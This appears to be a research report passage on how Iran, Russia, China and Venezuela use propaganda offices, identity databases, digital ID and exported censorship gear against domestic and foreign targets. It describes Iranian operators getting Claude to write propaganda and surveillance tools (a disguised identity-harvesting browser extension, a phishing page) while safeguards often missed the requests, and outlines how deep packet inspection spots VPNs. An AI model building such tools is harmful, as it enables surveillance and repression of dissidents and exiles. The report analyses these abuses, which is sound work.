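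Iranian officials present their propaganda as self-defence. According to the IRAM Center's *The Strategic Role of Iran's "Soft War" Narrative*, they describe soft war as a coordinated effort by foreign enemies, mainly the United States and Israel, to undermine Iran's state and society through means such as psychological pressure, diplomatic isolation and the spread of ideas that contradict the revolution. An Iranian academic article, *Restrictive and Prescriptive Principles of the Concept of "Explanation Jihad"*, likewise presents Khamenei's concept as a strategy against this threat. An official who sees a protest in Tehran and a broadcast from London as parts of one foreign attack has little reason to separate the response at home from the response abroad.

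Inside Iran, officials use the doctrine alongside censorship and religious instruction. In February 2023, a few months after the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests began, the Institute for the Study of War reported that officials were endorsing it while the Basij, a pro-government militia, planned more than 30,000 Quranic units aimed at young people. Shabtab News considers the doctrine a spectacular failure during those protests. It describes a replacement, Balagh-e-Mobin, a seminary-run headquarters for "cognitive" confrontation that opened on 21 June 2025, during the twelve-day war with Israel. It is unclear whether the Mashhad command room belongs to this headquarters.

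### The Catapult

Manjanegh, the Mashhad office's content factory, put the doctrine into practice. Dozens of activists in several provinces rewrote the security services' public reports for its personas. The office then paid to promote the results in more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some of them tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that protects the ruling system. Readers would see many apparently separate people arriving at the same view, with no way of knowing that an intelligence service had written the original.

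The bulletins were public, so the security services gave up no secrets in this process, which reused a method rather than data.

Users across the three operations had Claude write in Farsi as well as Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and they planned to work in 20 languages. They distributed the content on the Iranian platforms Eitaa, Bale and Rubika, on X, Instagram, Telegram, TikTok and YouTube, and through the ICCO's attachés. Anthropic lists these languages and channels for the three offices together, and the only channels it ties specifically to Manjanegh are Iranian.

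The offices also had both domestic and foreign targets. They attacked the Bahá'í, a religious minority that the Iranian state persecutes, and compiled databases naming international officials and Iranian opposition figures.

### What Category Three rests on

Anthropic placed the three operations in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because their content appeared on multiple platforms and IRGC-aligned channels on Eitaa and elsewhere had distributed it.

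The Category Three rating looks generous. That category requires people outside the operation to have spread the content on several platforms. Channels sympathetic to the IRGC are hardly outsiders to a programme that promotes IRGC narratives, and the Mashhad office was paying for promotion in some such channels. If these channels count as part of the operation's own distribution, the evidence fits Category Two.

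The rating also contains little information about foreign audiences. The Eitaa channels Anthropic observed reached Persian speakers inside Iran. Anthropic gives less evidence from foreign platforms, though its examples include a Threads account that attacked a news outlet called Nawapress. So the offices clearly had an audience at home, whether or not it believed them, but nobody has measured the effect of the Urdu, Malay or Spanish material.

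### Transfer or a single mission

The users described their work as a single plan to shape opinion at home and abroad. That description is consistent with the offices having developed their methods for Iranians and later used them on foreigners, but also with their having targeted both audiences from the beginning.

Khamenei's account suggests that influence at home and abroad is a single mission. MEMRI, a Washington institute that translates Middle Eastern media, analysed his speech on an anniversary of the death of Qassem Soleimani, the IRGC general whom the United States killed in 2020. MEMRI describes soft power and explanatory jihad as strategies that the government has used since the start of the revolution, both to manage its citizens and to motivate its armed allies in the region. The term "explanatory jihad" is much newer than the 1979 revolution, and a leader has reason to claim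 that a policy is as old as the state. Still, the revolution tried early on to win followers abroad, so the claim is plausible in outline.

The three offices probably have different histories. The ICCO works through attachés in other countries, so it was addressing foreign audiences before it had an AI model to write for them. The Mashhad office is the most likely to have moved from domestic to foreign work, because a provincial seminary has a mainly Iranian public and Manjanegh's known channels were Iranian. But neither the date the factory opened nor the date of its first post in another language is public, so nobody can show which kind of work came first.

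Bina's intended audience is also uncertain. Its user wrote messages in the official voice of an IRGC spokesperson, which could have been meant for Iranians, Arabs or both.

The offices resemble the Chinese military's "Three Warfares" more than the troll factory in St Petersburg, which targeted Russians before it targeted foreigners. Their messages to Iranians may still be a good guide to their messages to foreigners, since both come from the same bulletins. But similar messages would not be evidence that tools tested on Iranians will soon be used abroad.

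### The company that threatened American voters

Emennet Pasargad has operated under several names. It was called Net Peygard Samavat when the US government first sanctioned it in February 2019. The company then rebranded to evade the sanctions, according to the US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Iran Cyber Actors* (2021). It traded for a time as Eeleyanet Gostar, and by mid-2024 it was using Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan as a cover for hiring and finance. SecurityWeek's *US Posts $10 Million Bounty for Iranian Hackers* reports that American officials now call the group Shahid Shushtari, place it under the IRGC's Cyber-Electronic Command, and name Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar as its leader. Shirinkar was already a manager at the company in 2019.

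The U.S. Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* of two of the group's contractors, Seyyed Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, alleges that the group probed about eleven state voter websites in September and October 2020, before the presidential election. It also alleges that the hackers downloaded information on more than 100,000 voters from one state that had misconfigured its computers.

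They then posed as volunteers from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. In Facebook messages and emails to Republican members of Congress, Trump campaign staff, White House advisers and journalists, they claimed that Democrats planned to exploit flaws in registration sites to alter postal ballots. A video seemed to show a hacker doing something similar with absentee ballots, but the group had staged the break-in on its own server, using the stolen voter data to make it look real.

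Tens of thousands of registered voters got a different email. It threatened Democrats with physical injury unless they changed party and voted for Trump, and it included the recipient's name and street address.

The hackers also broke into a media company whose publishing system served dozens of newspapers, and tested whether they could alter or create stories. They tried to log in again the day after the election, but the FBI had already warned the company and the attempts failed.

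The campaign did not need a following, because an email containing a voter's own address can threaten them even if nobody shares it. In that respect, it has more in common with the Chinese police's harassment of exiles than with Spamouflage. Unlike the Chinese police, however, the attackers had to steal an American file to make their threats.

### What the company did inside Iran

In two sentences on the company's domestic business, the indictment states that it "purported to provide cybersecurity services within Iran" and had served the Iranian government, including the Guardian Council, which vets legislation and decides who may stand for election. The indictment does not name the services, which may have been ordinary computer security, and does not mention watching Iranians or shaping what they read. It therefore does not show that the company learned about manipulating elections at home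 before trying it in the United States.

The sanctions are less promising evidence than they first appear. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned the company in 2019 under Executive Order 13606, which targets grave human rights abuses that Iran and Syria commit through information technology. But *Treasury Sanctions Iranian Organizations and Individuals Supporting Intelligence and Cyber Targeting* (2019) describes an attempt to put malware on the computers of current and former American counterintelligence agents. The order applied because the company had helped the IRGC's Electronic Warfare and Cyber Defense Organization.

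According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Individuals and Entities for Human Rights Abuses and Censorship*, that organisation runs training courses for the IRGC and has tried to censor Iranians' access to Western media. It also received project reports from the hackers, which again fits the common-master pattern. One of the company's managers also gave technical support to an official in the IRGC's counterintelligence arm, which may have involved work on Iranians, though the Treasury did not specify the task.

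The FBI's *Iranian Cyber Group Emennet Pasargad Conducting Hack-and-Leak Operations Using False-Flag Personas* (2022) reports that the group attacked an American organisation in early 2022 to hurt the MEK, an exiled opposition group, and leaked personal information. The MEK is an enemy of the Iranian state, but the leaked information apparently came from the American organisation's own network, not from a police file in Tehran.

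The other hint is that the group scanned for internet-connected cameras in Iran after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Most of the scanning was in Israel, with some in Gaza, and the group put footage from Israeli cameras on servers for clients to view. The FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024) includes an image from an Iranian camera but no reason for the Iranian scans. The group could have been watching Iranians, but it could equally have been testing its scanner or looking for cameras that Israel might exploit.

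The group's earliest recorded information operation was already aimed at a foreign country. In late 2018 it posed as the "Yemen Cyber Army" and wrote messages attacking Saudi Arabia, according to the FBI's *Context and Recommendations to Protect Against Malicious Activity* (2022). However, the FBI writes these notices to help American companies defend their networks and has no particular reason to record what a contractor did for a ministry in Tehran, so the absence of domestic work from its files is weak evidence that there was none.

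The group's tools are clearer evidence that it did not depend on any domestic system. It searched the web for phrases such as "top American news sites" to find victims, scanned them with commercial or free programs such as Acunetix and SQLmap, and hid its activity with ordinary VPN subscriptions. It used LinkedIn, face-search services and leaked data to identify Israeli pilots and drone operators. It got servers by setting up two fake hosting companies and buying space from European providers. Any competent criminal gang could assemble the same tools, and an Iranian ban on domestic surveillance would not have removed any of them.

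The group's later operations also combined hacking with false identities. It tried to contact relatives of Israeli hostages while posing as Hamas's armed wing. In July 2024 it hacked a French company that runs digital displays, hoping to show images denouncing Israeli athletes at the Paris Olympics. It also posed as a French far-right group to threaten some of the athletes. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the European Union sanctioned the group in March 2026 over its Olympics operations and an earlier attack on the newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*.

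### The Cognitive Design Production Center

On 31 December 2024, the U.S. Treasury Department named another IRGC body, the Cognitive Design Production Center, in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*. It described the center as an IRGC subsidiary that had, since at least 2023, planned operations to inflame social and political tensions among American voters before the 2024 election.

That is nearly the whole public case against the centre. The notice identifies no operation, employee or account, and it does not mention any work inside Iran. It accuses the centre of planning operations but does not say that any were carried out. The word "cognitive" in the centre's name resembles the vocabulary of the Mashhad command room, but Iranian officials of all kinds talk about cognitive war, so the similarity is weak evidence that the two share staff.

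### AI in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, and the best direct evidence of AI in the propaganda that followed comes from the Bina case. In a campaign about the war, the user had false claims attributed to three American research institutions, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Brookings and RAND. This takes little effort, because a language model can imitate the style of an American think tank in seconds. A reader in Tehran may find an apparent admission from Washington more convincing than a statement from an Iranian official. A foreign reader might too, which is another reason the audience is hard to identify.

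Iranian operators used AI well before the war. In December 2023 Emennet Pasargad broke into an American internet television service and broadcast messages about Gaza read by an AI-generated news anchor. The group has also used commercial services to alter voices, enhance photographs and generate images. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five ChatGPT accounts that wrote a small number of tweets and articles for two known foreign-facing operations. One of these operations later resumed, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) found that its operators asked ChatGPT in Persian for short comments in English and Spanish about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics. Accounts posing as residents of the target countries posted the comments on X.

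Researchers at Clemson University found a similar network during the war, with about 60 accounts linked to the IRGC on X, Instagram and Bluesky. PolitiFact reports that some posed as Latina women from Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile, and others as people from the British Isles. They built followings by posting about subjects such as immigration and Scottish independence, then switched to defending the Iranian government after the strikes. The X accounts wrote 59,403 original posts, according to The Jerusalem Post. Neither outlet attributes the posts to AI. The personas resemble STORM-2035's, but this does not prove that the same people ran both networks.

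The Clemson network is also evidence against the claim that domestic control comes before foreign influence operations. Its operators built an audience by posting about other countries' politics and only later used it to defend the Iranian government.

A different network fits the claim somewhat better. Iran International reported research by Golden Owl on accounts that praised Iran's leadership and attacked supporters of the Pahlavis, the exiled former royal family. The network grew during crackdowns on protest and stayed active while the authorities had shut off the internet in Iran, so Golden Owl suggested that its operators either had privileged access or worked from outside the country. Only the first explanation would tie the network to the officials who control Iran's connections, and Golden Owl could not determine which was correct.

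### Grading Iran

Because the propaganda offices appear to serve both audiences at once, the table separates reuse from the question of which use came first.

| | Propaganda offices | Emennet Pasargad | Cognitive Design Production Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and command used at home and abroad | Likely | Not shown | Not shown |
| Methods used at home and abroad | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
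| Software used at home and abroad | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Data used at home and abroad | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Domestic use came first | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Only the rewriting of official bulletins in other people's voices gets the top grade. Anthropic saw users do this in Farsi and five other languages. Staff get a lower grade because the users described a plan for domestic and foreign audiences, but Anthropic did not match a named team to posts for each. The offices used an American company's model and ordinary social media, so there is no Iranian software to trace. Files on individuals appear in a separate case, which involves the security units behind the Arman case-file system and the accompanying voice-cloning work.

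The evidence on Iran is thinner than for Russia, where reporters got inside the troll factory, or for China, where GoLaxy's files leaked. Most of what is known about the Iranian offices comes from one AI company's observations of three accounts. Almost everything known about the contractors comes from the US government, which was investigating attacks on Americans. Emennet Pasargad's contract with the Guardian Council would be stronger evidence than another sanctions notice.

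## Identity records and digital ID

Identity records let a security service target one person by linking a name to a phone, an address and a family, whereas propaganda needs an audience. Iranian security units keep such records, and Russia and China are building digital IDs that make them easier to assemble. Abroad, these records, like Russia's files on Russians, should be most useful against exiles.

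### Arman

The two Iranian security units that fed the central system Arman worked differently and had no code or staff in common, according to Anthropic, which banned 16 accounts belonging to them. Each file in the system held a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Anthropic does not describe what officers entered there, but the label suggests that the files were meant to lead to action.

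One unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to maintain a database of Iranians' identity records and to have watched and profiled 6,388 people in a single year, or about 17 a day. No outsider has checked that figure, and the unit had reason to exaggerate it. Its access to Arman is better established, because it gave Claude the system's backend source code, which an outsider would be unlikely to have, and had Claude write a web front end. Anthropic also found evidence that the units responded to requests from senior officials and vetted candidates for government posts, so their work went beyond hunting dissidents.

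### Tying accounts to people

A file on someone's online opinions is useful only if officers know who runs the account. The other unit, based in Qom, relied on Claude to build tools for identifying account holders. Its main product was a Firefox extension called *al-Najm al-thāqib* ("the piercing star", a phrase from the Quran), disguised as a prayer-times utility. A member of the unit used it to harvest identities in bulk from major social networks. Browser extensions can read pages that a site shows only to logged-in users, which gets them past many defences against scraping.

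The unit also built a tool that identified the people behind messenger accounts, another that matched phone numbers to identities, and a phishing page that tricked people into entering their national ID numbers. The phishing page suggests that officers had trouble connecting pseudonyms to Iran's registers, though the registers themselves were probably adequate. Officers who could look up any citizen would have little need to ask for an ID number unless they did not know who the person was.

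A fourth tool mass-reported Telegram accounts to get them removed. It needs no identity data and works equally well against people inside or outside Iran. Anthropic reports that operators used the unit's tools to profile Iranians, but does not distinguish those living in Iran from those abroad.

Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but wrote much of the software. Building a page that looks up phone numbers resembles ordinary web development, which may be why the safeguards often missed it.

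### The 39 accounts and the cloned voices

The unit with offices across the provinces also ran a social-network analysis of 155,216 tweets and identified 39 Iranian opposition and diaspora accounts. Such analysis maps who replies to, reposts or follows whom, and then finds the accounts that connect the most people. Analysts can use it to choose whom to watch without reading all the posts.

The analysis started from tweets, which are mostly public, so it did not need Arman's files. Anthropic does not say how many of the 39 account holders lived outside Iran.

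A separate actor, working at the same location as one of the security units, produced propaganda. It used Claude's custom skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, to clone the voices of three Iranian writers, and prepared narratives in advance for the succession to the Supreme Leader. The intended audience was presumably Iranian, because neither the writers nor the succession would mean much to most foreigners. The shared location does not establish that the actor used the unit's files.

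### Number plates and phone identifiers

Another Iranian operator in the same report helped design a domestic mass-surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of identifiers from mobile devices. A number plate identifies a car, which may be borrowed or carry several people. Identifiers from nearby phones give officers a better idea of who was inside.

The same account compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces, which included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers and a roster of American personnel scraped from the captions of public military photographs. The operator also analysed the membership of a private Telegram group with 244 members, using an export made the same day. So one account did both domestic surveillance and foreign military targeting. But the naval data came from public sources, Anthropic did not report that the surveillance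 platform contributed to it, and locating ships is not an influence operation.

### Kashef

The best evidence that Iran uses domestic records abroad concerns another database, Kashef ("Revealer"). It belongs to Department 40, a unit of the IRGC's counterintelligence arm that security companies call Charming Kitten or APT35. Someone posted the unit's internal files on GitHub in October 2025, according to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The files include monthly performance reports signed by supervisors, and DomainTools describes the unit as driven by quotas.

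According to Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed*, agents could search the Kashef database for Iranians' phone numbers, call and text records, social media activity, home and work addresses, and movements. The system alerted agents when two phones of interest appeared in the same place. It held detailed information on dual nationals, journalists, embassy staff and employees of companies with foreign links. For years, Iran also required dual nationals entering the country to list their email addresses and social media accounts on a form, which linked the accounts to a passport without any hacking.

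The leaked documents describe the platform as a way to support overseas operations by the Intelligence Ministry and the Quds Force, the IRGC's foreign branch. An unnamed source told Iran International that Department 40 gathered information for an alleged 2022 plot to kill Israelis in Istanbul, including a former consul. Turkish media reported five arrests and the seizure of two pistols with silencers. Iran denies any role. The documents list gathering intelligence for assassinations among the unit's duties but do not mention the Istanbul plot.

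The evidence supports a grade of *likely* for the reuse of data abroad. The documents show what the database was for, and the source gives an example of its unit's work. But nobody has published a search in Kashef that led to a particular person abroad. DomainTools and Iran International relied at least partly on the same leak, so they don't count as two independent confirmations.

Kashef also held foreign data. Nariman Gharib, a cybersecurity analyst, told Iran International that the unit loaded the system with databases its hackers had stolen. The unit's reports describe breaking into the Abu Dhabi and Fujairah police, the airlines FlyDubai and EgyptAir, and a Jordanian municipality. These break-ins show how little information Iranian records gave the unit about foreigners.

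### From a record to a relative

Much of the file a state keeps on a citizen goes out of date when that person leaves. The phone number and address are no longer current, and the state cannot get the person fired from their old job. But their relatives often still live in the country. To use the file against an exile, officers link an online account to a name, look up that person's relatives, and put pressure on one of them.

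Anyone with the right tools can do the first part. The Qom unit had such tools, and commercial firms sell similar ones. Finding relatives is easier for a state because it holds the civil register, although a family's social media posts may reveal as much. The Chinese cases showed that pressuring them requires a police force inside the country.

No public case documents the whole sequence. Anthropic's account of the Arman units covers the first part but reports no pressure on Iranian exiles' relatives. The Chinese cases of the relatives in Xinjiang and the father under house arrest go further, but neither shows which database, if any, supplied the connection.

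Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) also point out in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* that Anthropic's cases do not prove the reconnaissance led to physical attacks. But exiles may change their behaviour without seeing an attack. The researchers' earlier interviews with people affected, summarised in *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), found fear, isolation, self-censorship and withdrawal from activism.

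Iranian operators also use methods that don't require state records. Filterwatch (2026), which follows internet controls in Iran, describes phishing against prominent Iranian-American journalists, malware spread through Telegram, and attacks from infrastructure linked to the Iranian government that took human rights activists' websites offline. Activists abroad also had personal details published online. Those details could equally have come from state records or a hacked inbox.

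Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, list more ways that governments could find critics abroad, including AI agents that unmask anonymous activists and map diaspora networks. They often do not say whether states have already used these tools or only could. They also warn that police cooperation through bodies such as INTERPOL can give repressive governments sensitive information about people in other countries.

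### Max and Russia's digital ID

Russia is building a system that would link accounts to names without phishing. Max is a messenger made by VK, a state-controlled technology company. VK's chief executive has said Max was modelled on China's WeChat. DFRLab's *The domestic Russian 'super-app' that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) describes how the state made the app hard to avoid. Since September 2025 sellers have had to install it on new phones, and banks, schools, public agencies and property managers have come under orders or pressure to use it.

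Meanwhile, the state blocked the alternatives to Max. Telegram was hardly reachable without special tools by mid-April 2026, and Max overtook it that month in average daily reach, with 68 million users in Russia to Telegram's 50 million, according to Meduza's *You already know Russia's Max messenger spies on users* (2026).

The digital ID connects a Max account to the person's profile on Gosuslugi, the state services portal. Белкин's *Льготникам рассказали, как получить удостоверение через мессенджер MAX* explains how people entitled to benefits can get one. They need biometric data on record, which they can arrange at a public service centre or a bank. They then press "create" in Max, which loads the document from Gosuslugi and displays it as a QR code that keeps changing.

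Officials counted 1.5 million of these IDs in January 2026 (Tatarstan's Ministry of Justice, *Gosuslugi are now available in the MAX messenger*, 2026) and more than nine million by mid-September (Ананьева, *Григоренко заявил о более 9 млн граждан, создавших цифровой ID в MAX*, 2026). People first used them mainly to prove their age in shops. In July, participating hotels began accepting them (Карпова, *Цифровой ID в мессенджере МАХ теперь позволяет заселиться в отель*, 2026), and in November the technology site CNews reported that drivers could also use them to show their licence and vehicle papers.

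The app also gathers information on its own. Meduza cites research showing that it sends VK a list of every other app on the phone, checks for virtual private networks and can monitor the address book. The Moscow Times' *«Передает данные ФСБ». Госмессенджер Max начал следить за лайками и комментариями россиян* (2026) describes a new privacy policy clause covering how users interact with channels and content, including which channels they join and leave. Russian law gives the Federal Security Service (FSB) broad access to such data through SORM, the system for intercepting communications.

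Researchers at InterSecLab, a digital security lab, ran the Max app on real accounts for nine weeks and read its traffic before it was encrypted. *The Max Messenger* (2026) concludes that VK can change how the app behaves for individual users without their noticing. According to The Moscow Times' *VK может удаленно включать слежку за пользователями Max* (2026), VK can remotely switch on functions that include transcribing voice messages, detecting VPNs and scanning the user's network. Max has no end-to-end encryption, so VK can read messages on its servers. The findings don't show how often VK does any of this. When an anonymous programmer published a similar analysis in May, the Max press office called it "fake" and said that user data was reliably protected.

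Control over individual accounts would help in pursuing exiles. An exile who refuses to install Max may still have a mother who uses it to talk to the school, the bank and the building manager, and whose address book contains the exile's foreign number. DFRLab makes the same point about contacts and relatives. CPJ's *Russian independent journalists fear MAX app, new online restrictions will hinder reporting* (2026) records fears among reporters inside and outside Russia that it will become harder to report securely and keep in touch with their audiences.

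Max began as a domestic service because registration required a Russian phone number. In March 2026 Moscow announced that people could register through operators in 40 countries in Latin America, Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. Meduza reports 39 foreign countries, so the count of 40 may include Russia. VK includes foreign users in its total of more than 120 million but does not say how many there are.

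Russia is also extending its identity systems to foreigners who deal with the Russian state. The ruID app for foreigners gained functions for drivers and students in July 2026, the technology site iXBT reported. A draft decree reported by the state news agency RIA Novosti in October would let foreigners register on Gosuslugi using biometrics. In occupied Ukraine, people increasingly need Max to use government services, including enrolling a child in school. Like ANO Dialog's offices there, this extends a domestic system to people under Russian military control.

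DFRLab argues that Max could support surveillance, recruitment and pressure abroad, but documents no case of this. There is also little evidence that Max would work well as a propaganda channel. By the end of April it had about 300,000 public channels, compared with more than 1.6 million on Telegram, and only five Max channels had over a million subscribers. Researchers at OpenMinds found inflated view counts, which suggests that officials struggled to attract even Russian readers.

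Security services that have the data cannot always use it well. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes a failed FSB project called Pauk ("Spider"), which was supposed to collect Russian and foreign media, combine them with the FSB's closed files, and pick out activists automatically. The contractor, a company in Kazan, could not build a stable service that connected the media to the files. As of May 2026, only about 7 percent of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI.

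### China's online identity service

China's national online identity service took effect on 15 July 2025, under rules issued by the Ministry of Public Security, the Cyberspace Administration and other departments. A user submits an identity document and a face scan through an app and receives a digital certificate and an "internet number", a string of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details. The service can then confirm the user's identity to a platform without giving it a name or ID number.

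Officials describe the service as voluntary and say it protects people from companies that collect too much data. Chinese platforms already had to verify their users' real names, so the main change is who does the checking. Companies may learn less about their users, but many platforms can come to rely on one verification service run by the police ministry. When the draft appeared in 2024, Chinese legal scholars objected that this could let the state follow a person's activity across the internet.

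I know of no documented case of China's digital ID service being used against anyone abroad. The service works only on platforms that accept it, which X and Facebook do not, so it cannot be used to identify a Chinese exile who posts there under a pseudonym. It would be more useful for identifying the exile's friends in China who discuss the posts on WeChat or Weibo.

### Venezuela's fatherland card

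Venezuela is a comparison case outside the three states because its government has reportedly used its identity system to pay for propaganda directly. The government introduced the "fatherland card" (*carnet de la patria*) in the winter of 2016–17 and used it to distribute subsidised food and cash bonuses. Reuters found in 2018 that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had a contract worth about $70 million that included work on the card's database, and that some ZTE employees worked inside the unit of the state telecoms company that managed the database. The database could record a cardholder's family details, income, medical history, party membership, social media presence and whether they had voted.

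Researchers and journalists have since reported that Venezuelans also connected their Twitter accounts to Patria, the online platform behind the card, posted the communications ministry's hashtag of the day, and received small payments in their Patria wallets. The ministry's hashtags and the existence of Patria bonuses are public. It is less certain how many people earned money for posting and how much they earned, and no public evidence indicates that ZTE designed this part of the system. The reporting supports a grade of *likely* for paid domestic posting.

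An identity system is well suited to organising online support because it already records who each person is, can link them to an account and has a way to pay them. The government therefore doesn't need a troll factory to recruit and supervise staff. It also gains a hold over people who depend on the same platform for food. But the system pays Venezuelans to support their own government, and though foreigners can see the hashtags, there is no evidence of a campaign to persuade them.

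### Use against exiles and foreign publics

| System | What it connects | Use against people abroad | Use to persuade foreign publics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arman | National ID, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts | Shown for staff, who picked out diaspora accounts; not shown for the files | Not shown |
| Kashef | Phone records, addresses, movements, social media activity | Likely | Not shown |
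| Max and its digital ID | Phone, contacts, channels followed, state identity documents | Not shown | Not shown |
| China's online identity service | A verified identity and accounts on participating platforms | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fatherland card | Benefits, family, party membership, social media accounts | Not shown | Not shown |

Operators need records that their own state does not hold to address foreigners by name. The Iranian hackers who threatened American voters took such records from a US state's website, and GoLaxy's files included Taiwan's household registration records. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operator who stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, though it does not report that anyone used them for propaganda.

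Good profiles can also be built without a state register. The MEK-linked network that impersonated an activist collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. It also used about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of them. The network worked from conversations and public posts and had no police power over its targets.

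Department 40 came closest to combining an identity database with persuasion abroad. Besides running the Kashef database, it set up Telegram groups to organise protests against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and one of its teams had orders to conduct psychological operations on public opinion. The database and the influence work therefore probably shared staff. Nothing in the published files suggests that the protest groups used Kashef, and its records of Iranians' phone calls would have been of little use in persuading Israelis to protest.

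## Selling control systems to other governments

Chinese and Russian companies sell foreign governments equipment for filtering the internet, intercepting calls and recognising faces, much of it first developed for use at home. ZTE's work on Venezuela's fatherland card was one deal in this large trade. These sales can be used to test one step in the claim, whether control at home improves a company's products, though they aren't influence operations themselves.

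### What Geedge's gateway does

Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, founded Geedge Networks in 2018. Slides presented at the IETF, an internet standards body, cite a speech describing the company as a way to sell Great Firewall technology along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than 100,000 of Geedge's internal documents later leaked to a group that included InterSecLab and Amnesty International. The group published its findings in September 2025, and two days later hacktivists put about 600 gigabytes of files online.

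Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits in internet providers' data centres and examines passing traffic using deep packet inspection, which looks at the content and pattern of the data as well as its destination address. Encryption hides most of the content, but many encrypted connections begin by naming the site in clear text, and apps leave recognisable patterns in the size and timing of their traffic. The gateway can therefore spot a VPN, a service that hides which sites a person visits, even when the VPN's address is on no blocklist.

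Each rule in the system tells it to block a connection, only monitor it, or let it through. The software can block a connection by forging a message that makes both computers close it. Lantern, which makes a tool for getting around such systems, indexed the leaked code. Its index, *China (Great Firewall)*, also shows how much the system depends on an up-to-date list of app signatures. One update at a provider in Xinjiang raised the share of traffic the system could identify from 23 to 68 percent within days.

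Geedge's customers decide what to censor. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) explains that local staff use a simple management program to choose which VPNs to block, while Geedge updates the underlying engine remotely from China. The company also keeps a shared database of VPN and proxy addresses collected from all its installations, so an address discovered in one country can go on the blocklist in another almost immediately. Each foreign customer thus improves the product for the others, and probably for its users in China too.

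Besides blocking, the systems can locate individual users, cut off the internet region by region, infect users with malware and flood websites with traffic until they fail, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

### The buyers

Kazakhstan seems to have been Geedge's first foreign customer. Its government had wanted to read encrypted traffic since at least 2015, when the state telecoms company announced that every user would have to install a "national security certificate". The certificate would have let the authorities intercept and decrypt traffic between users and websites. That plan stalled, and a second attempt in 2019 failed after Google, Mozilla and Apple opposed it. The Diplomat's *Did Kazakhstan Import a Commercialized Version of China's Great Firewall?* (2025) dates the start of Geedge's relationship with Kazakhstan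 to around this time. A leaked document lists equipment running three Geedge products in a national centre and 17 other cities by 16 October 2020.

Ethiopia followed in about 2021, after war broke out in Tigray. Pakistan and Myanmar followed in 2023. InterSecLab found evidence of one more government customer it could not identify. A deployment sheet for Myanmar lists 26 data centres and dashboards monitoring 81 million simultaneous connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Great Firewall springs huge leak*. Geedge helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp.

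Pakistan bought censorship equipment from a company in a democracy before it bought any from Geedge. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the country's first firewall to 2018 and to Sandvine, a Canadian company. Geedge replaced it in 2023 with a system built partly on Sandvine's old hardware and Western components. Geedge did not supply the government's separate phone-interception system, which can spy on more than four million people at a time.

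The leaked code, settings and fault reports for named sites are strong evidence that Geedge installed these systems, but weaker evidence of what the buyers did with them. Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China's Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* (2025) argues that the gateway gives the junta an unprecedented ability to find, arrest, torture and kill civilians. Three months later, Tong and Cai agreed that the junta could use the gateway to target activists and journalists, but found no direct evidence that it had.

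Researchers also found no explicit orders from the Chinese state in the leak, but state companies helped with the sales. Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape* reports that a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation shipped Geedge's technology to Pakistan. In October 2020, someone using an account at CEIEC, another of its subsidiaries, changed the deployment code from a control centre in Kazakhstan. According to the IETF slides, CEIEC had earlier exported firewall technology to Venezuela. These links are good evidence of official support. But Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (2025) quotes *Wired* reporting that financial targets and competitive bids shape this industry as much as ideology does. A company that wants customers therefore has reason to sell to Ethiopia even without state orders.

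### Xinjiang came after Kazakhstan

Writers on the leak often say that Geedge tested a product on people in Xinjiang and then sold it abroad, but the dates complicate this account. Global Voices calls the region a testing ground, and Tong and Cai write that foreign clients can "inherit" features first refined inside China.

| Date | In China | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Researchers form the MESA lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | |
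| 2014 | MESA's traffic-analysis platform goes into large-scale use | |
| December 2018 to January 2019 | | Code and settings for Kazakhstan, one file naming the operator Kazakhtelecom |
| October 2020 | | Geedge products listed in 18 Kazakh locations |
| About 2021 | | Work in Ethiopia begins |
| 2022 | Xinjiang project begins; weekly traffic reports date from at least July | |
| 2023 | | Work in Pakistan and Myanmar begins |

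The platform underneath Geedge's gateway was used in China before it was sold abroad. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reproduces the MESA lab's own timeline, which includes a cybersecurity job for the Communist Party's 2012 congress. Many of Geedge's developers came from the lab, including its chief technology officer, Zheng Chao.

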